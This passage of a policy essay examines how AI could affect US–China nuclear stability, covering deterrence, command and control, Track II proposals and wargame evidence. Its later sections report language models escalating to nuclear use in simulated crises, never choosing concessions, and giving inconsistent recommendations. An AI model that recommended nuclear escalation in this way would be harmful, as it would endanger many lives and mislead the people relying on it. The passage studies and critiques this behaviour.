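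Scharre thinks a successful disarming strike is "super unlikely", and a hypothetical example illustrates why. Suppose China had 100 mobile launchers and the United States had a 99 per cent chance of destroying each one, independently of the rest. The chance of destroying all of them would be about 37 per cent (0.99^100). To raise that to 90 per cent, the United States would need a 99.9 per cent chance of destroying each launcher. An attacker who made this calculation would probably not strike, but the defender doesn't know the attacker's success rate and has to allow for the worst. Scharre believes this kind of fear partly explains why China is building more nuclear weapons, and Stokes considers it a possible reason.

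Chinese experts also worry about entanglement, in which military systems depend on each other so closely that an attack on one affects another. Jiang (2026), in *Chinese Perspectives on Arms Control and Strategic Stability in Emerging Technologies*, connects this concern with China's arms control white paper of November 2025, the first to give a chapter to space, cyberspace and AI. An American captain might disable a Chinese satellite link for ten minutes to protect a helicopter. If the PLA also used that link for nuclear orders, Chinese leaders could mistake the disruption for the start of a nuclear attack.

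The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) published a volume of East Asian perspectives, edited by Saalman (2019), in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk*, and held a workshop in China. Its 2020 report, *Artificial Intelligence, Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk*, drew on the workshop's findings and proposed that nuclear-armed states work together on AI safety and agree on concrete limits to AI in their nuclear forces. Five years later, SIPRI's *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* concluded that AI brings speed and precision but also uncertainty, which could weaken deterrence and make inadvertent nuclear use more likely. It also found that states generally agree on human control over nuclear decisions but not on what it means in practice.

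### Horowitz's reply

Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, accepts that all this could happen but thinks many of the warnings assume that armed forces will act against their own interests. Militaries want their weapons to work, and leaders want to control escalation themselves, so both have reasons to keep unreliable software away from nuclear decisions.

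Horowitz also thinks mobile forces will stay hard to hit. An attacker who locates a launcher still has to pass on its position and send a weapon, and the launcher may have moved by the time the weapon lands. A navy would need a very large number of sensors, better batteries and better underwater communications to follow submarines. Horowitz concedes that the risk grows if technology advances faster than experts expect, and AI has done so. In a 2017 survey he cites, AI researchers estimated, on average, that AI was about 45 years from doing mathematical research, but it was doing so within nine. The obstacles he describes at sea are largely physical, though, so better software removes only some of them.

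Horowitz's own theory is that the danger depends partly on how much people trust the machine. They tend to trust a new technology too much at first, then too little after it disappoints them, and about the right amount once they have enough experience. In 2003, American crews trusted a Patriot missile-defence system that misidentified friendly aircraft, with fatal results. Too little trust can also be dangerous if officers ignore software that has correctly identified a false alarm. On this view, the risk is greatest when a military uses AI widely before its people know where it fails. Hegseth's 30-day target for new models leaves little time to learn where they fail.

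The other is a government's confidence in its second-strike capability. If leaders are sure that enough of their weapons would survive an attack, they have little reason to gamble on automation. If they fear losing them all in minutes, they may want machines that can respond faster than people. Horowitz thinks North Korea and perhaps Pakistan would be more tempted than the United States, and that autocratic leaders might trust machines more than their own officers. The theory also implies that American AI that hunts Chinese launchers could push Beijing towards the kind of automation that Americans fear.

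Horowitz admits that there is almost no evidence yet of how militaries will use AI in their nuclear forces. His reply also does little to ease the worry about conventional war, because he accepts that governments afraid of losing such a war very quickly might prepare to launch on warning or give local commanders advance authority to fire.

### AI that launches, warns or advises

Nuclear command and control consists of the people, sensors, communications and procedures behind the use of nuclear weapons. Much of the argument about AI in it depends on what job the AI would do. Hardly anyone wants AI to launch weapons. Biden and Xi agreed that people should decide whether to use nuclear weapons, and AI Frontiers points out that China's "chairman responsibility system" reserves that decision for the chairman of the Central Military Commission. A study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for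 proposals from the PLA found none about nuclear decisions.

AI Frontiers concludes that no leader would ever give such a decision to a machine. The Soviet Union came closer than that suggests. It built a system called Perimeter to make sure that it could retaliate even if an attack killed its leaders. By most accounts, Horowitz writes, the system would have passed launch authority to local commanders if the general staff did not respond after an attack. (Experts disagree about whether it was ever fully in service.)

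Warning of an attack is a harder case. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported five incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, knew that the system was new and thought that a real attack would involve far more missiles. Ground radars picked up nothing, so he reported a malfunction. The satellites had detected sunlight reflecting off clouds. 80,000 Hours asked Scharre whether a modern language model might have reasoned as well as Petrov. Scharre said it might, but that the problem was how reliably it would do so, since nobody has data from real nuclear attacks to train or test it on. He would prefer to have AI argue that an alarm is false and let people check its reasons.

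CNAS's *Averting AI Armageddon* (2025) treats AI's potential to become a single point of failure as one of the main factors in the risk. Petrov could compare the satellite warning with radar, but he might not have been able to if one AI system had merged both feeds into a single estimate.

American and Chinese positions differ slightly on human control of warning and surveillance systems. The 2022 American commitment to keep a person in the loop extends to warnings. Sun Chenghao, writing for the Brookings Institution, would require a person in or on the loop for nuclear command, but would let some surveillance systems run with nobody in the loop because they do not directly trigger lethal action. The two approaches could conflict over a satellite that watches both fishing boats and missile launches.

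Advice is the hardest to regulate. Sun considers a complete ban unrealistic and wants the two countries to also weigh the benefits of AI in nuclear command. Qi says AI is "embedded" at many points in systems that people also run, so controlling the launch button would not be enough. According to AI Frontiers, leaders are unlikely to follow a machine's advice against their own judgment. But Qi also worries about leaders who rely on staff who have relied on AI. A president who never consults a model could still read a briefing written largely by one.

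### What American and Chinese experts have proposed together

Since October 2019, Brookings and Tsinghua University have run a Track II dialogue (unofficial talks between experts and former officials) on AI and national security. It had held 14 rounds by June 2026. In 2024, Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* reported that the two teams agreed on human oversight of AI weapons, human responsibility for any decision to use nuclear weapons, and applying the laws of war. They had also begun a glossary that compared the two governments' definitions without trying to merge them.

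In *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, a later exchange between members of the dialogue, Sisson divides an AI-powered crisis into four phases: initiation, action, effect and response. In the destroyer incident, the captain's decision to jam the frigate would be the initiation, the jamming itself the action, and the frigate's blank screens the effect. The Chinese captain's response could then start another crisis. Dividing a crisis this way helps governments see where they could step in, for example with a rule against jamming or a call before anyone responds. It does not show how likely a crisis is, and Sisson says there is no accepted method for estimating that.

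Colin Kahl, a former senior Pentagon official, responded by listing possible measures. Both countries would promise that a person must authorise any use of a weapon in peacetime encounters. They would also promise not to use AI to interfere with each other's nuclear command systems or to fake official messages. The first promise would stop the destroyer's guns from firing automatically while it shadowed a frigate, although a captain might be reluctant to switch off the last defence against a missile. That promise would not clearly cover the jammer, which had alarmed the Chinese captain.

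Kahl admits that such promises would be hard to verify. The same software can run on civilian and military networks, and a drone that uses AI may look exactly like one that doesn't. Inspectors could learn more by examining the software, but they might also learn how to defeat it. Scharre answers that some promises need no inspection, because each country would keep them for its own sake. That seems right for human control over nuclear launch. The argument is less convincing for a promise not to interfere with an enemy's command systems, since breaking it could bring a large advantage in a war.

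Sun warned that a country could keep its promise and still have little real human control. He wrote that in many systems the person's role shrinks to "formal approval or symbolic oversight". The officer with eight seconds to approve a recommendation would satisfy Kahl's rule. Sun wants governments to be able to show that control is real, and suggests keeping detailed records of AI errors.

The two sides disagree most about whether trust has to come first. Xiao Qian, of Tsinghua, called rebuilding basic trust "the only viable path forward" and said that American technology restrictions look like containment to China. R. David Edelman, an American participant, said in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) that the dialogue depends on mutual interest, not mutual trust. Kahl likewise wants to begin with measures that neither country would regret. If Xiao is right, even modest steps may have to wait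 for better relations.

Qi's proposed crisis channel would require less trust than most such proposals. Officials would use it only to try to establish whether an AI-related anomaly was real, local, faked or spreading, not to settle blame or end the crisis. They would fill in a short template covering when the problem occurred, what it affected, how sure they were of the cause, any signs of deception and what they had done to contain it. If the American patrol boat went silent, Chinese officials could reply that their frigate had not touched it. The American captain might not believe them, but would have a reason to send the helicopter before trying the jammer.

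The channel would have to be quick. Dong Ting, another contributor to the Tsinghua collection, writes that one of Khrushchev's messages to Kennedy in 1962 took nearly twelve hours to receive and decode, and that the hotline set up in 1963 later gave leaders a few hours to think. At two in the morning, the two captains off Taiwan would need an answer within minutes from someone with the authority to give one.

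## What wargames with people and with language models have shown

There has not yet been a US–China crisis in which both sides relied on AI, so most of the evidence comes from wargames, in which players make decisions in an invented conflict, and from simpler experiments. In some of these studies, people command AI systems. In many more, language models play the leaders by themselves. Very few test people who make decisions after receiving an AI's advice, although that is closest to what both militaries are building.

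### People in command of AI systems

In 2020 Wong and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, published *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*, which drew on a wargame with AI and autonomous systems. Players could set how independently their systems acted, and they changed the settings during the conflict to signal resolve. Keating (2026), in *How AI could make wars go nuclear*, describes a thought experiment by Horowitz that suggests why this might work. In it, President Kennedy programs American weapons during the Cuban missile crisis to fire on any Soviet ship that tries to run the blockade. If Soviet leaders believed that Kennedy could no longer stop the weapons from firing, they would have more reason to turn their ships back.

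Such a threat works because the person making it gives up the option to hold fire. In RAND's game, the speed of the autonomous systems also led to inadvertent escalation. The researchers expected machines to be worse than people at understanding an opponent's signals, especially attempts to de-escalate. Because this was one exploratory game, it shows that people can lose control this way but not how often they would.

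CSIS ran a more controlled test in early 2023. Its paper *Algorithmic Stability* describes two tabletop exercises with 29 players, each with at least ten years' experience in national security. They played Green State, which had a treaty with a small country that was in a dispute with a nuclear-armed rival, Purple State. CSIS had written Purple's moves in advance. The first round was a standoff. In the second, Purple struck two of the ally's bases, and in the third it attacked Green's own satellites, early-warning radars and airfields. CSIS randomly split the players into two groups. Both knew that Purple had built AI into its forces, but only one knew how much.

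Players who knew more about Purple's AI and those who knew less did not differ significantly in how forcefully they first responded, which parts of Purple's network they attacked, or how they rated the risk of nuclear war. In the third round, the players who knew less retaliated more forcefully, though still without nuclear weapons. They had also probed more in the first round, when about 60 per cent of their choices were mid-level moves that would test Purple's reactions, compared with 36 per cent in the other group.

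The experiment can't support CSIS's conclusion that AI does not pose risks on its own. The players commanded no AI, and Purple would have escalated whatever they did, so the game couldn't show whether two fast-moving sides would provoke each other into escalating. Each group had about 15 people, so CSIS could also have missed a moderate difference between them. The third-round result is more useful because it suggests that people may respond more violently when they don't understand a rival's AI. That gives both governments a reason to explain some of how they use AI.

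Stanford University's Hoover Institution has run a game about Taiwan in which players decide how much to leave to a machine. In a session in autumn 2025, political staffers and China specialists in Washington played the vice-chairs of China's Central Military Commission. A naval commander asked them to switch on an AI hub that could coordinate the defences of every Chinese ship in the region and fire in response to threats. The hub had never been used in combat and had reached 95 per cent accuracy in tests. According to *How AI could make wars go nuclear*, every group kept a human in the loop, however dangerous the crisis became. A few days later in the game, the system malfunctioned anyway, fired on an American ship and killed some of those aboard.

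The designers scripted the malfunction, so it can't show how likely such a failure is. To estimate that risk, they would have needed to know how often the system faces a decision, how often it gets one wrong and how often a person catches the error, none of which the game measured. For example, if one recommendation in 20 is wrong, and every wrong one is to fire on a harmless ship, there is about a 64 per cent chance of at least one such recommendation over 20 encounters (1 − 0.95^20). The chance of a wrongful shot is the same if officers approve every recommendation, but falls to about 10 per cent if they catch nine errors out of ten.

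The caution of Hoover's players is better evidence than the malfunction. Under pressure, they left the final decision to humans, whereas RAND's players had treated autonomy as a way to show resolve. But Hoover's players were Americans guessing what Chinese generals would do, and no real ships were at risk.

### Language models deciding alone

Language models can play far more wargames than people can, and much more cheaply. Stanford HAI's *Escalation Risks from LLMs in Military and Diplomatic Contexts* (2024) summarises an early experiment by Rivera and colleagues, in which all five models tested in a simulated conflict escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and some used nuclear weapons. Lamparth and colleagues (2024) compared models with 107 national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. According to Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), the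 models in that study were more aggressive than the experts and very sensitive to how the researchers framed the scenario. Developers have since replaced the models used in both studies.

A third game from that year shows why aggression is an imperfect measure of danger. In *Artificial Instinct* (2024), from the National Security Institute at George Mason University, an AI and a group of people each played the US National Security Council in a Taiwan crisis. The AI was more cautious. The people escorted ships through a Chinese blockade and told Beijing that they considered its attack on an American satellite an act of war. China backed down against the people but invaded Taiwan when it faced the AI. One comparison proves little, but a researcher who counted only forceful moves would have rated the AI the safer player.

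Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, had three newer models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) play the leaders of two nuclear powers loosely based on the Cold War superpowers. The 21 games lasted 329 turns in total. Each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. They had 30 options, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

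In 95 per cent of the games, at least one side reached the level that Payne classes as tactical nuclear use, meaning strikes on military targets with smaller nuclear weapons. (The same percentage appears in the headline of King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026), but there it refers to games in which both sides made nuclear threats or similar signals.) The models differed in how far they went:

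| Model | Tactical use or above | Strategic threat or above | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% of its games | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

GPT-5.2 never deliberately chose all-out war. It reached all-out war twice, both times because a random accident in Payne's simulation made its action more severe than it intended. No model chose any of the eight options for making concessions, even when it was losing.

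The 95 per cent figure may overstate actual use, because it counts every choice at or above the tactical level, and two of the higher options are threats rather than attacks. The rules also rewarded escalation. The side that chose the more forceful action gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game. In one scenario, the models were told that success required "decisive nuclear action". The game therefore gave the models reasons to escalate that a real president would not have.

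Payne also found that GPT-5.2 reached the tactical level in 17 per cent of open-ended games but in all games with a fixed final turn, and that its win rate rose from zero to 75 per cent. However, the games with deadlines also had different scenarios, such as an imminent nuclear attack or a plot to overthrow the government, so Payne could not isolate the effect of the deadline. The deadline gave the model a last chance to win but did not shorten its time to think. Its position was therefore closer to that of a commander about to lose contact with missile batteries than to that of an officer with eight seconds to approve a shot.

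A much larger experiment by CSIS and the company Scale AI found far less nuclear use. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) asked eight American and Chinese models what a government should do in 151 scenarios, about half of them crises or conflicts. They varied the country and wording and asked every question five times, producing about 380,000 answers. In the crisis scenarios, every model recommended using nuclear weapons less than 2 per cent of the time. Threats were more common, and the share of answers that recommended either threatening or using nuclear weapons ranged from 8 per cent for ERNIE to 23 per cent for GLM.

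ERNIE and GLM are both Chinese, so Jensen and colleagues do not attribute the differences to the developer's country. CSIS had been less cautious three months earlier. *The AI Escalation Danger Trump and Xi Must Address*, which two of the same researchers wrote for CSIS before the May 2026 summit in Beijing, warned about Chinese models in particular. It reported that DeepSeek had recommended using nuclear weapons more than 10 per cent of the time in a study of seven models. In the August results, DeepSeek, like the other models, did so less than 2 per cent of the time.

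The models were also inconsistent. All five answers agreed on only 43 per cent of the crisis questions. On 24 per cent, the same model recommended a nuclear option in some answers and a non-nuclear one in others. An officer who asked only once would not know that the next answer might be quite different. The models also chose nuclear options more often when advising North Korea (31 per cent of the time) than when advising the United States (10 per cent), although some of that gap may reflect real differences in doctrine.

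Jensen and colleagues had no human answers for comparison, and their multiple-choice format left out private messages to the rival, consultation with allies and requests for more information. These are among the main ways people try to stop a crisis, and the players in the 2023 CSIS games relied heavily on diplomacy and intelligence gathering.

### Three explanations for the escalation

In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory expected AI players to escalate, but at first the players didn't. The researchers set up a crisis between two nuclear-armed countries, Red and Blue, with a long-standing border dispute. When the AI players set their own aims, they avoided war, though they carried out some nuclear demonstrations. League and Dawson then gave Red new tactical nuclear weapons, and the players again found ways out of the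 crisis. In a third version, the researchers told Red to resolve the dispute on its own terms, and the players used nuclear weapons.

League and Dawson suggest that the goal of the game causes the escalation. Payne puts more weight on the models themselves, which behaved very differently under the same rules. He suspects that training on human feedback gave GPT-5.2 a preference for restraint that pressure could overcome. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, point to the text models learn from. Writing on nuclear strategy covers threats and resolve in much more depth than how to end a war or live with a defeat. Governments also publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons to make their threats credible.

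An experiment with different languages gives the training-text explanation some support. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), a model advised the only nuclear-armed side in a contest over an invented resource called "oranium". The first nine rounds were fixed, and the model chose only the final move. Jensen and colleagues report in their summary that some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English. The goal and the rules were the same in both languages, so the difference may come from the text available in each language or from differences in later training. The result also raises the possibility that American and Chinese staffs would get different advice from the same model by asking in their own languages.

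The difference in goals could partly explain why Payne's results differ from those of Jensen and colleagues, who offered no reward for winning. But the two studies differ in many other ways, and League and Dawson ran each version of their game only a few times. League and Dawson also let players describe their own moves, whereas Payne's models chose from a list. They propose running a few hundred games with one model and one scenario, varying the goal and the list of moves separately, to measure how the game influences the results. To separate the influence of the model from that of its training text, researchers would also need to compare models trained on different text.

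If the goal turns out to be the main cause of escalation, the danger would remain. Military planners give their software goals, and either side might choose the goal of resolving a dispute over Taiwan on its own terms. But it would also mean that better instructions could help. In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025), a prompt that asked models to reflect on de-escalation cut violent escalation by more than 80 per cent, as did a lower "temperature", the setting that controls how random a model's answers are. With the prompt, nuclear actions fell to zero, although they had already been rare.

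### People advised by AI

Games between language models reveal more about the models than about how people would handle a crisis. Panda and Reddie call it a "category error" to treat such games as a substitute for human wargames, and RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War* also finds that abstract contests between models offer limited insight into real escalation. In practice, models are more likely to advise commanders than to replace them. Keating reports that the general in charge of American forces in South Korea already consults ChatGPT regularly for help with command decisions.

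The most direct evidence on how people use such advice comes from two linked surveys. The first, which Horowitz and Kahn published in 2024, covered 9,000 adults in nine countries, including China and Russia. Participants tried to identify a military target, received advice from either an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. This let the researchers measure automation bias and its opposite, algorithm aversion, in which people reject good advice because it comes from a machine.

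In May 2025, cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, took part in the same experiment. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compares 236 cadets with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from the earlier survey. The cadets were better at judging when to trust the algorithm. This fits Horowitz's argument in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that experience improves people's trust in machines, although Kahn and colleagues say they cannot prove that military training caused the difference.

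The result is encouraging, but the study's conditions were very different from a crisis. The cadets were students, not serving officers, and they answered a survey that typically took 12 minutes, with no opponent reacting to their choices. The researchers could tell when someone had trusted the algorithm too much because identifying a target has a right answer, but when a captain has to judge what a Chinese frigate intends, nobody may know the right answer until it is too late.

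Better AI may also make automation bias worse. Kahn and colleagues cite earlier research in which people made more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate system than with one whose accuracy varied, presumably because they stopped checking it. Too little trust can also be deadly. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that information.

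Very little of this evidence concerns human–machine teaming in a crisis. The two surveys measure how people respond to AI advice, but not whether it leads them to escalate. The games at RAND and Hoover simulated an escalating crisis but tested how people command machines. In a more recent game, NSI's *Playing the Adversary* (2026), people played NATO countries against a Russian team run by AI. It found that the AI could put sustained pressure on human decision-makers, but the AI was their opponent rather than their adviser. None of these studies gave experienced officers AI advice in a US–China crisis and compared their decisions with those of officers without it.
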